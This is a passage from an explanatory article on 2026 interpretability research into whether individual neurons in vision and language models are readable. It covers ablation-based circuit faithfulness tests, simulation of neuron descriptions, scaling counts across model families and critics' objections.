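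The retraining is a good controlled comparison because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata trains it today, so better tools alone can't explain the difference. The measurement is weaker, because people judge whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" by looking at what activates it. Some older networks may also be better understood through combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared individual neurons with such combinations in AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. That result fits both Cammarata's view that older architectures cause the mess and the view that neurons are the wrong unit to study.

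For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can take strongly negative or strongly positive values, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. He recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that his own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

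Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job, and he advises against relying on it too heavily. A neuron with two clean poles can also have two unrelated jobs. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job expands step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

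### Switching neurons off

To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron and see what happens to the output. They can't tell just from looking at what activates it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb in the right form. The score *m* was the gap between the model's ratings of the right and the wrong form. The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected this score, kept a set *C* of the most important ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. They then calculated

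faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons can do the job without the others. In the reverse test, they fixed only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the ability if no other neurons can take over.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results in both tests, although the model has 458,752 neurons at each position in the text. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features, partly because they measured a layer's output after its last matrix had mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before this step made their circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with the features.

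A small set of neurons isn't necessarily readable, but a second experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to an explanation. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires first identifying the state. The researchers found small groups of neurons that represent this intermediate step, and could change the model's answer by changing them. They also point out that sparse autoencoders only approximate the original activations, which leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that their features can be polysemantic too.

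*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, stud

ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%.

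*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an earlier architecture that made neurons more readable, perhaps only because it moved the superposition into small activations that nobody looked at. If the Qwen model's computation depended mostly on weak activations, removing them should have had a much larger effect than 2.9%. But that figure is an average and could hide a large effect on a few kinds of text.

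Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time in the easy case, where the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation of this kind could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, but the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

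*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model rather than what makes it fire. Like the neuron in Sanderson's basketball example, a real neuron always adds the same direction, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

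In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because the "John" neuron passes the test despite its unrelated inputs. They also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so Sanderson's single basketball neuron is too simple. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

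Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers per token, and all 458,752 neurons write to it, or 112 for each number. So sparse autoencoders could still be useful there even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

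### What the critics dispute

The first critics of Cammarata's essay mostly questioned its importance. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who has also defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the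 public an unrealistic picture.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their experiments, which came out in November, but Hilton's is as strong as before. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together.

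A study from late November shows how much work remains. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. In every dense family, larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total.

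| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Someone who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons in the largest model would need more than three days for a single token. This is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, since those only had to account for the difference between a singular and a plural verb, while the 286,000 have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts.

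The study's title goes further than its data, which concern the number of neurons and not whether anyone can read them. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate. Two of its other findings weaken the case for readable neurons in mixture-of-experts models. First, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, though ranking all of them together would lower this to 12%. Second, the router may explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other models, expert neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting them with a simple clustering method worked almost as well. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

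The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model. An explanation of a neuron is most useful if it predicts what the model will do in such cases, and we should learn more from it than from reading the prompt.

Results on practical uses are mixed so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on explaining whole networks. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that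 can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

### Returning to the digit network

How readable a neuron looks depends partly on choices unrelated to accuracy. Cammarata changed the architecture of InceptionV1 and got readable neurons from the same photographs. Pearce and colleagues got clearer strokes from digit networks by adding noise to the training images. The "John" neuron looked confusing until Shone and Dunlap examined its output. Sanderson tried one architecture and one set of training images, and looked only at the weights into the first hidden layer.

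The newer methods would be easy to try on 3Blue1Brown's network. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has ten outgoing weights, one for each digit. It adds its activation times each weight to the input of the corresponding output neuron, so the layer's 160 outgoing weights determine what it can contribute. A neuron that raises the inputs for 3, 5 and 8 and lowers the input for 1 would have a fairly clear role, even if its incoming weights looked like noise.

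One could then repeat the experiment of Arora and colleagues by fixing neurons at their average activation and recording which digits the network starts to get wrong. A layer of 16 neurons has only 65,536 subsets, so an ordinary computer could test them all. Unlike pictures of single neurons, the results would show which neurons matter and which can replace one another.

Even then, neuron labels based on real digits might not predict the network's output for random noise, because noise can activate combinations of neurons that no digit activates.
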